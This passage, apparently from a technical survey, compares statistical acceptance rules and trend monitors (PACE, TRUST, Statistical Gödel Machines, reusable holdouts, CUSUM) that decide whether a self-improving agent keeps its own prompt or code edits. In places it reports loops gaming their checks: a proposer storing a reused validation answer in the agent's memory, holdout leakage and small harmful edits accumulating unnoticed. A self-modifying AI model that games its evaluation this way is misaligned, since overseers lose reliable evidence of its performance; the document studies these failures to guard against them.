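| True gain, in points | Chance of winning each disagreement | Greedy acceptance | Exact paired test at 5% | Betting test, λ = 0.5, threshold 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 38% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
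| 5 | 60% | 63% | 5% | 2% |
| 10 | 70% | 85% | 15% | 6% |
| 15 | 80% | 97% | 38% | 17% |
| 20 | 90% | over 99% | 74% | 43% |

With this little data, both tests reject most real improvements. The betting test misses even a 20-point gain more than half the time. If the tester will stop at 10 disagreements, lowering the betting test's threshold to 8 raises its chance of accepting a 15-point gain from 17% to 51%, which is higher than the exact test's chance.

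The experiments by So and colleagues show the same trade-off. With 40 tasks, an exact paired test at the 5% level accepted an edit with a real gain of 7.5 points in 8% of decisions, while greedy acceptance kept it in 96%. A gain of 7.5 points is three tasks out of 40, and even three wins with no losses give a p-value of 0.125, which is above the 5% threshold. At the 20% level, the test accepted the edit in 54% of decisions, but it also accepted 17% of edits that deleted a redundant safety instruction, most of which had almost no real effect on task success.

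Whether missed gains matter more than false acceptances depends on the proposer. Suppose it generates 20 candidates, each of which either raises the true score by 10 points or lowers it by 5, and that these effects add up. If four are good, the acceptance rates above imply an expected gain of about 21 points under greedy acceptance and 6 under the exact test. If only one is good, the expected result is a loss of about 7 points under greedy acceptance and a gain of 1 under the exact test. A strict test is therefore most useful when good candidates are rare or when a bad one does a lot of damage.

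### The PACE experiments

ZayxShawn published PACE in June 2026 with experiments on very small agents, built on Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5, 1.5 or 3 billion parameters. The loop edited each agent's system prompt and left the model's weights fixed. In the main experiments, the agents solved grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. A separate language model proposed one prompt edit per round, and the acceptance rule used results from the same 40 development tasks throughout the run. ZayxShawn kept a further 120 tasks for an audit, separate from the rule's decisions, and counted an acceptance as false if accuracy on those tasks didn't rise.

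In the controlled experiments, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so the possible edits included one known large improvement, deleting that instruction, among ordinary edits. The stochastic experiments had no planted improvement. The agent ran at a temperature of 0.7, so its answers varied from run to run and the development scores were noisy. The table gives averages over five runs for the controlled experiments and three for the stochastic ones.

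| Experiment | Model size | Rule | Accepted per run | False acceptances | Change in audit accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 1.5B | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | +57 |
| Controlled | 1.5B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +57 |
| Controlled | 3B | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | +54 |
| Controlled | 3B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +74 |
| Stochastic | 0.5B | Greedy | 20.7 | 82% | −5 |
| Stochastic | 0.5B | PACE | 0.3 | 33% | 0 |
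| Stochastic | 1.5B | Greedy | 15.3 | 72% | −3 |
| Stochastic | 1.5B | PACE | 0.3 | 33% | −1 |
| Stochastic | 3B | Greedy | 13.3 | 100% | 0 |
| Stochastic | 3B | PACE | 0 | none accepted | 0 |

In every controlled run, PACE accepted the planted improvement and nothing else. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, greedy acceptance also found the improvement and reached the same final accuracy, but it kept two or three other edits per run, and a third of its acceptances lowered audit accuracy. With the 3-billion-parameter model, its results had a standard deviation of 30 points across runs, compared with 4 for PACE. ZayxShawn considers the 20-point difference in averages to be within the noise of five runs, and claims that PACE is more reliable, not that its average is higher. The smallest model was left out of this experiment because it couldn't solve these problems even without the harmful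 instruction.

PACE also used about 18% fewer development problems per run than greedy acceptance with a 1.5-billion-parameter model (1,712 compared with 2,080). As published, the algorithm stops early only when it accepts a candidate, so the reduction should be smaller when nearly all candidates are bad. A simple addition would be to stop once winning every remaining task couldn't bring the candidate's wealth to 20, which can't cause any extra false acceptances.

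In the stochastic experiments, greedy acceptance kept changing the prompt in response to noise. The damage was clearest for the smallest model, whose accuracy fell by 4.9 points with a standard deviation of 3.0. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 3.1 points with a standard deviation of 7.0, so that drop could easily be chance. PACE accepted one candidate across three runs at each of the two smaller sizes. The reported false-acceptance rate of 33% makes sense as an average over three runs in which the one accepted candidate was false.

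With 120 tasks, the audit can mislabel a small real gain as false. It also ran the agents at temperature 0, while the development scores came from agents at 0.7. An edit that made the answers more consistent at 0.7 might have no effect at 0, so the audit measured a somewhat different true score from the one the loop was optimizing. These problems might explain some of greedy acceptance's false acceptances, but probably not a rate of 72% to 100%.

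ZayxShawn found similar results on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, and on the ARC-Challenge science questions, with three runs each. In the stochastic versions, greedy acceptance kept 12 to 16 edits per run, 67% to 93% of them false, while PACE accepted no edits.

### How much of the benefit comes from the betting test

In the controlled experiments, a fixed-size paired test, like PACE, accepted only the planted improvement and reached nearly the same final accuracy. In the stochastic experiments, it accepted fewer than one candidate per run. Most of PACE's advantage over greedy acceptance therefore seems to come from requiring strong paired evidence rather than from using an e-process to measure it.

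ZayxShawn argues for the e-process on the grounds that it doesn't need a sample size chosen in advance. PACE kept the planted improvement, with no false acceptances, when α varied from 0.01 to 0.10 and the development set from 20 to 80 tasks. ZayxShawn says the fixed-size test did worse across this range but gives no figures. The improvement was also easy to detect. A gain of 57 points means about 11 more wins than losses on 20 tasks and 23 on 40, so eight straight wins come quickly.

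The results were less clear with a milder harmful instruction, whose removal improved the score by about 18 points. PACE gained 14 points on average with no false acceptances. Greedy acceptance gained the full 18, but 17% of the edits it kept were harmful. An 18-point gain produces about seven more wins than losses on 40 tasks, and PACE needs at least eight wins, so it can reject even an improvement this large by chance. ZayxShawn concedes that PACE is unsuitable when real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one is worse than accepting a bad edit. In that case, a larger development set or a higher α would help.

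The experiments also leave open whether the results apply to larger agents. They used one family of small models, one proposer and a loop that edited only prompts. PACE needs only the paired results, so it could in principle test edits to code or tools as well, but ZayxShawn didn't try this.

*SAGE* provides some evidence from larger models (DeepSeek-V4-flash, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.6) on five benchmarks. Its acceptance rule caps regressions and weights losses more heavily than wins in the fixed-size exact test. If a loss counts twice as much as a win, for example, the candidate must win significantly more than two thirds of disagreements. An 8–0 record would still pass at the 5% level, with a p-value of (2/3)⁸ = 0.039.

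With equal numbers of proposed edits, agents under this rule finished with higher scores than those under greedy acceptance in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 8.73 points on average. Comparing results task by task without the significance test accounted for 6.20 of those points, and adding the test accounted for the other 2.53. *SAGE* does not report variation between repeated runs, so the smaller differences could be noise, although an advantage in all 20 combinations is unlikely to be. Like PACE, the rule can miss small gains, because a count of wins and losses may never reach significance when an edit helps consistently but only slightly.

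Both methods limit the error rate for one decision at a time. With α at 0.05, a loop that tests thirty worthless candidates may still accept up to 1.5 of them on average, compared with 11 in the earlier greedy example. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) instead sets a fixed error budget that all the edits in a run share.

Both also reuse the same tasks from round to round. The calculation behind PACE assumes that a candidate that is no better in general has at most an even chance of winning each disagreement. But if earlier results on the 40 development tasks influence the proposer, it may write hints that fix only those tasks. The candidate would then win most of its disagreements without a higher true score, and PACE would accept it. ZayxShawn's theorem doesn't cover this influence. The only evidence that the influence is harmless comes from the audits,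 in runs where PACE accepted one candidate or none.

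## Limiting wrong acceptances over many revisions

A loop that tests thirty worthless candidates at the 5% level has up to a 79% chance of accepting at least one, if the errors are independent. In a long run, the highest of many scores is also partly luck, and a proposer that learns from old results may start fitting the test tasks.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a loop produces 30 versions of the coding agent's instruction file, all with a true score of 0.60, and scores each on its own draw of 40 tasks. The standard error is 0.077. The largest of 30 independent normal errors averages about 2.04 standard errors, so the highest score will be about 0.76. This looks like a gain of 16 points, although all the versions are equally good.

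This inflation grows slowly with the number of versions, from 12 points with ten versions to 19 points with a hundred. With 30 versions, scoring each on 160 tasks instead of 40 would halve the inflation to 8 points.

Scoring every version on the same 40 tasks also reduces the inflation, because an easy set of tasks then raises all 30 scores together. The remaining noise comes from the agent's own randomness. In the earlier example with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, this noise has a standard error of 0.054, so the inflation falls to about 11 points. To remove the inflation entirely, the loop has to score the winning version again on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

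### What happens when the loop stores a lucky score

If a loop stores the incumbent's score instead of re-running the incumbent, each candidate has to beat the best score so far. If all versions are equally good and the noise is independent, the first candidate does so with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/3, and the thirtieth with probability 1/31. The probabilities for all thirty candidates add up to the earlier figure of about three false acceptances.

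The inflated score then blocks real improvements. After thirty rounds, the stored score is likely to be around 30 out of 40, although the incumbent's true score is 0.60. A candidate with a true score of 0.70 must pass at least 31 tasks to replace it, and does so only 20% of the time. If the loop re-ran the incumbent on a fresh draw, the same candidate would win about 80% of the time. Because the loop usually rejects this 10-point gain, someone watching the scores might wrongly conclude that the agent had reached its limit.

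### How a held-out set leaks

A held-out set is independent of the candidates only until the loop starts using it to accept or reject them. Each decision depends on the held-out tasks, and later candidates build on those decisions.

Total scores alone can leak a lot about the answers in a held-out set. Suppose the set has 300 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 100 sheets of random answers. They reverse all the answers on every sheet that scores below half, then answer each question by majority vote across the sheets. The combined sheet will get about 68% on the held-out set and 50% on new questions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes this kind of attack. An agent loop can produce a similarly misleading gain without anyone intending it, by keeping many small edits that each happened to raise the same score.

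The leak is worse when the proposer can read the tasks. In the stress test by Gao and colleagues, the agent wrongly answered one of the 20 reused questions, about the lead remix on an album of Lady Gaga remixes, so the proposer stored the question, its correct answer and the supporting sentences in the agent's memory. When validation repeated the question, the agent retrieved the answer, its score on that item rose from 0 to 1, and greedy acceptance kept the edit.

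On 100 test questions, the edit lowered the average score from 54.55% to 48.00%. Thirteen answers got worse and none improved. One question asked who had formed a South Korean boy group with a particular debut album. The word "album" alone triggered the Lady Gaga memory, which changed how the agent selected source passages and caused it to leave out the one it needed. The agent still named the right company but cited the wrong evidence, so it scored 0 on a measure that requires both to be correct.

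### Revealing less about the held-out tasks

Fresh tasks for every decision would prevent the leak, but a loop with 30 rounds and 40 tasks per round would need 1,200 of them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, propose a way to reuse one set. The proposer can study a training set freely but can reach the held-out set only through a mechanism that works like this:

1. Compare the candidate's training score with its held-out score.
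2. If they differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, return the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out tasks.
3. Otherwise, return the held-out score with random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget of such answers.

Queries that don't overfit therefore use up very little of the held-out set, so it can be used for a great many of them. But the noise has to be large enough to hide the effect of any single task. With 40 tasks, one task moves the score by 2.5 points, so the noise would be about as large as the gains expected in most loops. The method suits held-out sets with thousands of items.

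Blum and Hardt designed their remedy, the Ladder, for competition leaderboards. It publishes a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a fixed step, and rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step. With a step of 0.05 and a best score of 0.70, the Ladder reports 0.70 for a submission that scores 0.73 and 0.75 for one that scores 0.77. The error in the published best score then grows only logarithmically with the number of submissions, but the Ladder doesn't test whether each new leader is better than the last.

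Coarse feedback helps because it limits how many comparisons the loop could reach. Suppose the proposer learns only whether the loop kept each candidate, and the run ends after 30 rounds or three acceptances. Each new candidate then depends only on the earlier yes-or-no decisions and on random choices independent of the held-out tasks, so the loop could reach 4,525 comparisons. Dividing a 5% error rate among all of them keeps the chance of any wrong acceptance during the run at or below 5%, even though every round uses the same tasks. Under the exact paired test, a candidate would need 17 wins without a loss, compared with 10 if each of the 30 rounds had fresh tasks.

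Without the limit of three acceptances, there are about a billion possible comparisons and a candidate needs 35 straight wins. If the proposer reads full transcripts of the held-out runs, the number of candidates it could reach has no useful limit, and this argument gives no protection.

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves more generally that a self-modifying agent keeps a guarantee of generalising from samples to new data, whatever the distribution, only if the set of models it can reach has bounded capacity. Capacity here measures how many different patterns of answers the set can fit. Because the theorem covers the worst possible distribution, an agent without this bound may still generalise well on ordinary tasks, but without that guarantee.

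### Two error rates for a whole run

A run-level guarantee can limit either of two quantities:

- the probability that the run contains any false acceptance, which statisticians call the familywise error rate
- the expected share of acceptances that are false, which counts as zero if the loop accepts nothing.

Gao and colleagues call the second quantity the false evolution rate. If a run accepts ten edits and one is false, the run fails by the first standard and has an error share of 10% by the second.

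Limiting the expected share of acceptances that are false is more lenient than limiting the chance of any false acceptance only if the loop finds real improvements. If no candidate is better than its incumbent, every acceptance is false, so the share is 1 if the loop accepts anything and 0 otherwise. Its expected value then equals the chance of at least one false acceptance. The expected share is also an average over runs, so it reveals little about any particular run. An expected share of 10% could mean that a tenth of the accepted edits are bad in every run, or that all of them are bad in a tenth of runs and none are bad in the rest.

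Both standards require more evidence than a single test does, so both miss more real improvements. If a 5% limit on the chance of any false acceptance is divided equally among 30 candidates, PACE's betting test would need a wealth of 600 instead of 20 to accept an edit, which takes 16 straight wins instead of 8. Limiting the share of accepted edits that are mistakes lets the loop require less evidence once it has accepted some edits, because one more mistake is then a smaller part of the total.

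### How the Statistical Gödel Machine divides its error budget

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace Schmidhuber's formal proofs with statistical tests and limit the probability of any false acceptance. The user sets a total error budget δ. The loop then works as follows:

1. Propose candidates and, if useful, screen them on development tasks.
2. Choose one candidate, then fix its code, the scoring rule and the test.
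3. Set aside part of the budget, αₖ, before looking at any confirmation results.
4. Compare the candidate with the incumbent on new confirmation data.
5. Accept the candidate if the test passes at level αₖ. The loop doesn't get αₖ back either way.

The probability of a false acceptance at attempt k is at most αₖ. The probability of at least one false acceptance in the whole run is at most the sum of these levels, which never exceeds δ. This holds even if each candidate depends on all the earlier results. The run therefore improves monotonically with probability at least 1 − δ, meaning that every accepted edit raises the true score. This guarantee requires a fixed definition of the true score and an evaluator that candidates can't change.

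The budget can be divided in several ways. For δ = 0.05, the table shows the level for each attempt and, in brackets, the number of straight wins the exact paired test would require. A single test at 5% requires five.

| Schedule | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 10 | Attempt 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, δ/30 | 0.17% (10) | 0.17% (10) | 0.17% (10) | 0.17% (10) |
| Harmonic, for 30 attempts | 1.25% (7) | 0.63% (8) | 0.13% (10) | 0.04% (12) |
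| δ/[k(k+1)], for any number of attempts | 2.5% (6) | 0.83% (7) | 0.05% (12) | 0.005% (15) |

Equal shares suit a run of known length. The other schedules give larger shares to early candidates, which makes sense if the largest improvements come first. Screening saves budget under every schedule because only candidates that reach confirmation use it.

Wu and colleagues tested the Statistical Gödel Machine on a problem small enough that they knew every true score. The loop adjusted the number of intervals in a numerical integration routine, and the score was the share of 36 integrals that came out within a set tolerance. They ran 2,000 loops of 40 rounds each. When the loop accepted any candidate that scored higher than the current version on eight sampled integrals, 76.5% of loops contained a false acceptance, and the average final score was 75.82%. The Statistical Gödel Machine had no false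 acceptances and averaged 77.66%, but it used 8.9 times as many evaluations.

A separate 5% test for each candidate did just as well on this problem, with no false acceptances and a final score of 77.68%. With a stricter tolerance, the simple rule also made no mistakes and reached the same score as the others, so the extra testing had no benefit in that case.

In synthetic runs with a mixture of helpful, useless and harmful edits, the Statistical Gödel Machine reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance to 0.15–0.20%, compared with 3.35–3.95% under separate 5% tests. But nearly all of the mistakes it avoided were acceptances of edits with no effect. Even under the separate tests, at most one run in 2,000 accepted a harmful edit. The Statistical Gödel Machine also ended with lower scores in all four settings and used more evaluations. In one setting, it accepted 5.03 helpful edits per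 run, compared with 5.36 under the separate tests.

The drop in power explains these losses. For one size of improvement, the test accepted a candidate 28.7% of the time at the 5% level but only 4.6% of the time at the level for a tenth attempt. No test with the same 512 observations could have accepted it more than 14.6% of the time at that level, so a better test would have recovered only part of the lost power.

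Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier with two rounds of proposed changes to its learning rate. The loop compared each candidate with its predecessor on 25,000 random draws from a pool of about 50,000 images. The first candidate was right and its predecessor wrong on 3,941 draws, and the reverse was true on 954, so the loop accepted it. For the second candidate, these counts were 401 and 405, and the loop rejected it. On separate images, the first change raised accuracy from 65.36% to 77.35%, and the second would have raised it to 77.39%.

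The same images can be tested again if each test draws a new random sample from a fixed pool, but the results then only support claims about accuracy on that pool. Two decisions are also too few to show how often the method errs over a long run. Wu and colleagues do not count several of their earlier, longer training runs as certified improvements, because the recorded evidence doesn't support the acceptances.

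### Why a fixed budget eventually stops progress

If each test can collect only a limited amount of evidence, a fixed error budget also limits how many real improvements the loop can accept. Wu and colleagues prove that the expected number of acceptances is then finite, even if the loop runs forever.

Suppose each test has 10 disagreements, and the best candidates win each one with probability 0.7. Any set of results is at most (0.7/0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 29 times as likely for such a candidate as for one that wins each disagreement with probability 0.5. A test with error rate αₖ therefore accepts the better candidate with probability at most 29αₖ. If the error rates add up to 0.05, the loop will accept at most 1.45 candidates on average, however long it runs and however many good candidates it finds.

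With 20 disagreements per test, the same calculation gives a limit of about 42. A loop meant to run indefinitely therefore has to gather more evidence per decision over time or give up this kind of guarantee.

### Sengupta's anytime-valid certificates

Sengupta's coding agent builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine and may edit its own instructions and limits. Each edit needs a certificate that records the decision, the evidence and the share of the error budget it used. The certificates are anytime-valid, which means the loop can check the evidence after every result.

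The budget doesn't require a planned number of attempts. Attempt k receives

αₖ = δ / [3.39 · k · ln²(k+1)],

where 3.39 makes the levels add up to δ. Sengupta points out that the more obvious constant, 2, would overspend the budget by 69%, turning a 5% limit into 8.5%. Compared with δ/[k(k+1)], this schedule leaves more for very late attempts, but only after about the fiftieth.

The acceptance rule computes a lower confidence bound on the candidate's average gain over the incumbent on the same tasks, then subtracts a penalty for how far the edit shifts the distribution of scores. The penalty is included because deploying a new version can change the tasks and data the agent encounters later. Its size depends on a sensitivity constant that the user must supply, and Sengupta knows of no valid way to estimate this constant during a run. The statistical tools inside the loop are proven, but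 he describes the safety of the complete loop as a conjecture.

The experiments provide little evidence about how well the certificates work. Sengupta switched this acceptance rule off in the main runs because a round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 minutes for all the other components combined. In the only run that tested the rule by itself, it accepted no edits. The agent solved 36 of 52 programming tasks in that run, and a control run with the same configuration solved 29. This difference of seven tasks is therefore luck, and it is larger than the full system's gain of five over the same control.

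### How TRUST relaxes after each acceptance

Gao and colleagues' method, TRUST, limits the expected share of acceptances that are bad. It counts an acceptance as bad only if the true score falls by at least a chosen tolerance ε. In the main experiment, ε is 10 points and the limit q on the expected share is 30%.

If B is the budget left, s the fraction of it to spend this round and R the number of acceptances so far, then TRUST tests the next candidate at level

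α = s · B · (R + 1), up to a fixed maximum,

and deducts α/(R + 1) from the budget. With q = 0.30 and equal shares over 30 rounds, each round costs 0.01. The first candidate faces a level of 0.01, so its e-process has to reach 100. After one acceptance the level is 0.02 and the threshold 50. After four, the threshold is 20, the same as PACE's.

The proof uses the fact that a bad acceptance after R earlier acceptances can make up at most 1/(R + 1) of the final total. Each round therefore adds at most α/(R + 1) to the expected share of bad acceptances, which is the amount the rule counts against q for that round. These amounts add up to at most q, so the expected share is at most q.

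A language model can raise or lower the fraction s after reading the proposed edit and the results of earlier rounds. It must set s before the new results come in, so its mistakes can waste the budget but can't invalidate the guarantee. In one of the six experimental settings, the agent's final score averaged 44.91% when a model adjusted s and 43.78% when it didn't, a difference smaller than either figure's standard error.

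TRUST tests whether the candidate is less than 10 points worse, and this tolerance makes a tie count as evidence that it is, whereas PACE ignores ties. With a bet of 0.5, a win multiplies TRUST's evidence by 1.61, a tie by 1.056 and a loss by 0.5. TRUST averages four bets of different sizes. Before any correction for reused tasks, seven wins, three losses and 30 ties bring its evidence to about 10.7, compared with 2.14 for PACE.

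TRUST corrects for reuse by requiring better results on tasks used in earlier rounds. The experiment drew 40 tasks per round from a pool of 200, so about 20% of the tasks in the second round had been used before, rising to about 89% by the eleventh. Setting β = 0.01 allows for reuse making an unacceptable candidate look up to 2 points better on old tasks. When all the tasks are old, the results must therefore show that a candidate is less than 8 points worse, instead of 10.

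### The TRUST experiment

Gao and colleagues compared five acceptance rules on HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles), DROP (reading questions that need arithmetic or counting) and the APPS programming problems. They used the models DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. Each loop ran for 30 rounds with five random seeds, and the proposer could change the agent's reasoning instructions, choice of sources, memory and workflow. They measured the results on 300 separate test tasks that never influenced the loop.

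The starting agents had deliberate weaknesses. On HotpotQA, for instance, the instructions told the agent to answer with the first title on the page and ignore the rest. These weaknesses made large early gains possible, and the later rounds tested whether a rule would preserve them.

The table shows averages over the five seeds. An acceptance counts as false here if it didn't raise the test score, with no tolerance. Gains and drawdown are in percentage points.

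| Setting | Gain, greedy | Gain, PACE | Gain, TRUST | False acceptances, greedy | False acceptances, TRUST | Drawdown, greedy | Drawdown, TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 7.87 | 10.15 | 11.58 | 64.67% | 10.00% | 4.96 | 0.02 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 20.66 | 26.42 | 27.72 | 44.67% | 0% | 4.01 | 0 |
| DROP, DeepSeek | 36.24 | 29.70 | 31.47 | 35.28% | 0% | 5.38 | 0 |
| DROP, Qwen | 15.15 | 13.22 | 17.22 | 37.38% | 0% | 3.37 | 0 |
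| APPS, DeepSeek | 33.89 | 28.68 | 34.55 | 41.08% | 0% | 8.48 | 0 |
| APPS, Qwen | 28.03 | 26.24 | 26.53 | 50.44% | 6.67% | 3.59 | 0.27 |
| Average | 23.64 | 22.40 | 24.84 | 45.59% | 2.78% | 4.96 | 0.05 |

TRUST's advantage in stability is large and consistent, but its final score is only 1.2 points higher on average than that of greedy acceptance. TRUST was clearly ahead on HotpotQA, but greedy acceptance ended higher in two of the six settings, by 4.8 points on DROP with DeepSeek and 1.5 on APPS with Qwen. With five seeds, the DROP gap could be chance, while the APPS gap is more than four standard errors if we treat the two sets of runs as independent.

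Greedy acceptance did this well despite its many mistakes because it also accepted more of the edits that raised the test score (38% to 60%, compared with 11% to 21% for TRUST). A few repairs to the planted weaknesses probably account for most of the gains under every rule. Improvements to an agent without such obvious faults would be smaller, and a strict rule is more likely to miss them.

PACE was nearly as stable as TRUST, with false acceptances averaging 1.1% and almost no drawdown. TRUST ended 0.3 to 5.9 points higher in all six settings, so its benefit over PACE is that it accepts more good edits.

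The two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine rejected almost everything, even though Gao and colleagues set δ at 0.5, which allows a 50% chance of a false acceptance in each run. One version accepted no edits in any run, and the other accepted three across all 30 runs. Under the formula that Wu and colleagues give for the less strict version's test, a candidate scored on 40 tasks has to be ahead by 32 points in the first round and 52 in the thirtieth. The test is nearly impossible to pass with so few tasks because it assumes very little about how the scores vary. The result is therefore evidence against using this test with this batch size, more than against trying to control false acceptances at all.

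### What TRUST's guarantee leaves out

The measured results are much better than the guarantee. At the settings used, the theorem allows an average of 30% of accepted edits to lower the true score by 10 points or more. It does not limit how many accepted edits lower the score by less than that. Eight accepted edits that each lower the score by 5 points would take an agent from 0.60 to 0.20, and its rate of bad acceptances would still be zero.

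Testing on more tasks makes TRUST more likely to accept a slightly worse candidate. If a candidate's true score is 5 points below the incumbent's, it is less than 10 points worse, so TRUST's evidence in its favour tends to grow as tasks are added. With 40 tasks that evidence will rarely reach the threshold, but with a few thousand new tasks per round TRUST would accept almost every such edit.

Gao and colleagues include these smaller losses in a separate bound on the final gain and on drawdown, where each accepted edit can contribute a loss of up to ε. If ε is 10 points, four acceptances could lower the score by 40 points and still be within the bound. Wu and colleagues cite 2021 work by Feng, Emerson and Simon on updates to medical prediction models, which calls this gradual decline "bio-creep". One safeguard would be to test each candidate against a fixed earlier version as well as the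 incumbent, so that small losses can't accumulate unnoticed.

The guaranteed minimum gains in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution* avoid the problem. However, when an edit's real gain is small, showing that it helps at all takes far more evidence than showing that it does little harm.

TRUST can't simply set its tolerance to zero. Gao and colleagues tried several values on HotpotQA with DeepSeek:

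| Tolerance | Gain, in points | False acceptances | Drawdown, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none accepted | 0 |
| 5 points | 4.87 | 0% | 0 |
| 10 points | 11.58 | 10.00% | 0.02 |
| 15 points | 11.59 | 57.68% | 5.33 |

At 15 points, TRUST behaved much like greedy acceptance. The useful range is narrow, and a developer with a different agent or batch size wouldn't know in advance what it is.

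The correction for reused tasks, β, is just as hard to set. The guarantee holds only if β is at least as large as the real bias from reuse, and Gao and colleagues offer no way to determine that from data. The bias depends on how much the proposer learns about the old tasks, and a proposer that stores their answers could produce a bias larger than any small β. In the same setting, β = 0 gave a gain of 10.97 points with 23.33% false acceptances, β = 0.01 gave 11.58 points with 10%, and β = 0.05 gave only 2.80 points with none. A developer could estimate the bias by comparing accepted edits on old and new tasks, but that requires the new tasks that the correction was meant to save.

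## Monitoring score trends while the loop runs

An acceptance test compares two versions and decides whether to keep one edit. Even a careful test can accept edits that make the score slightly worse, so the true score can fall a little at a time. A trend monitor detects gradual change by tracking scores from round to round and raising an alarm when they have moved further than noise would explain.

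Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, defines a monitor by the time of its alarm:

τ = the first round t in which Wₜ > b.

Wₜ is a statistic calculated from all the scores so far, and b is a threshold high enough to make false alarms rare while the system behaves normally. The alarm means behaviour has probably changed, but it doesn't identify the edit responsible. A rising trend also doesn't show that each edit helped. Acceptance rules and change detectors can be used together. *Many Steps into One* (2026) contrasts rules that accept one change at a time with a detector that later retires items from an agent's memory.

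### Moving averages and fitted slopes

The simplest monitor averages the last w scores:

Mₜ = (xₜ + xₜ₋₁ + … + xₜ₋w₊₁) / w.

For the coding agent, the score from one round of 40 tasks has a standard error of 0.077, while the average of five rounds has a standard error of 0.035. But the average responds more slowly to change. If the score suddenly falls by 8 points, the five-round average drops by only 1.6 points per round. Neighbouring averages also share four of their five scores, so several rising averages in a row are weaker evidence of improvement than they look.

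An exponentially weighted average, Zₜ = λxₜ + (1−λ)Zₜ₋₁, reduces the weight of old scores gradually instead of dropping them all at once. With λ = 0.2, its standard error settles at a third of a single round's. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) lists it among the standard methods for monitoring medical AI systems.

A fitted slope uses the whole run. If t̄ is the average round number and σ is the standard error of one round's score, then

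slope = Σ(t − t̄)xₜ / Σ(t − t̄)², with standard error σ / √Σ(t − t̄)².

Over 20 rounds, the sum of squares is 665, so the slope's standard error is 0.077 / √665 = 0.003, or 0.3 points per round. The slope has to reach 0.6 points per round to be two standard errors above zero, a gain of about 11 points between the first round and the last. A loop that steadily gained 5 points would usually show no clear trend. Using 160 tasks per round would halve the required gain, and running 40 rounds of 40 tasks would reduce it to about 8 points.

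A slope also shows only the average direction. Suppose the true score climbs from 0.60 to 0.75 over the first 12 rounds and then slips to 0.70 by round 20. The fitted slope averages 0.59 points per round, almost the same as if the score had risen steadily by 11 points over the 20 rounds, even though the agent has been getting worse for the last eight.

### Adding up small shortfalls

The cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, responds to recent falls without a fixed window. It keeps a running total of how far scores have fallen short of a target μ₀:

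Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + (μ₀ − xₜ) − k).

The total starts at 0, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. A small allowance k is subtracted each time so ordinary shortfalls don't build up. Taking the maximum with 0 keeps a long stretch of good scores from hiding a later decline.

Suppose the coding agent normally passes 70% of tasks, and a change lowers this to 62%. The monitor scores batches of 50 tasks, with μ₀ = 0.70, k = 0.04 and h = 0.20. A batch then adds 0.66 − xₜ to the total, as in this invented run, where the fall happens after batch 2:

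| Batch | Passed, of 50 | Score | Added to the total | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 0.72 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 2 | 34 | 0.68 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.60 | +0.06 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 33 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 29 | 0.58 | +0.08 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 32 | 0.64 | +0.02 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 30 | 0.60 | +0.06 | 0.22 (alarm) |

None of these scores is as much as two standard errors below 0.70, so a rule that tested each batch separately could easily have missed the fall. After the fall, each batch adds an average of 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.04 to the total, which takes about 0.20 / 0.04 = 5 batches to reach the threshold. Allowing for noise makes the average delay slightly longer.

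The allowance is half the size of the fall for a reason. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, derives the method from a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the scores would be with and without the shift. For normally distributed scores and a fall of size δ, each new score changes the logarithm of that ratio by

(δ/σ²) × [(μ₀ − xₜ) − δ/2].

When k = δ/2, CUSUM adds up the expression in square brackets. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, this choice of the allowance k gives the shortest average delay in detecting a shift of size δ among all CUSUM charts with the same rate of false alarms.

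### Delay and false alarms

Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. The usual measure of both is the average run length, the expected number of samples before an alarm. SAS, a maker of statistical software, advises choosing k and h so that it is long while the process is on target and short after a shift. For the coding agent with k = 0.04, the approximate figures are:

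| Threshold h | Average delay after a fall to 0.62 | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3 batches | 24 batches |
| 0.20 | 5 batches | 180 batches |
| 0.30 | 8 batches | 1,100 batches |

The detection delay grows roughly in proportion to the threshold, while the time to a false alarm grows exponentially. A somewhat higher threshold is therefore often worth the extra delay, unless each bad batch does serious harm.

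CUSUM is slow to detect a drop smaller than its allowance. If the agent's success rate drops by 3 points, each batch lowers the total by 0.01 on average, so the total reaches the threshold only when several batches score unusually low by chance. With h = 0.20, detection takes about 25 batches. A smaller allowance would detect the drop sooner but produce more false alarms.

### What breaks the standard formulas

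These calculations assume that errors are independent from round to round. Errors are correlated if, for example, the loop draws its tasks from a slowly changing queue and neighbouring rounds share an easy or difficult project. If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring rounds and halves with each further round, the slope's standard error rises from 0.3 to about 0.47 points per round. A steady gain then has to reach about 18 points over 20 rounds, rather than 11.

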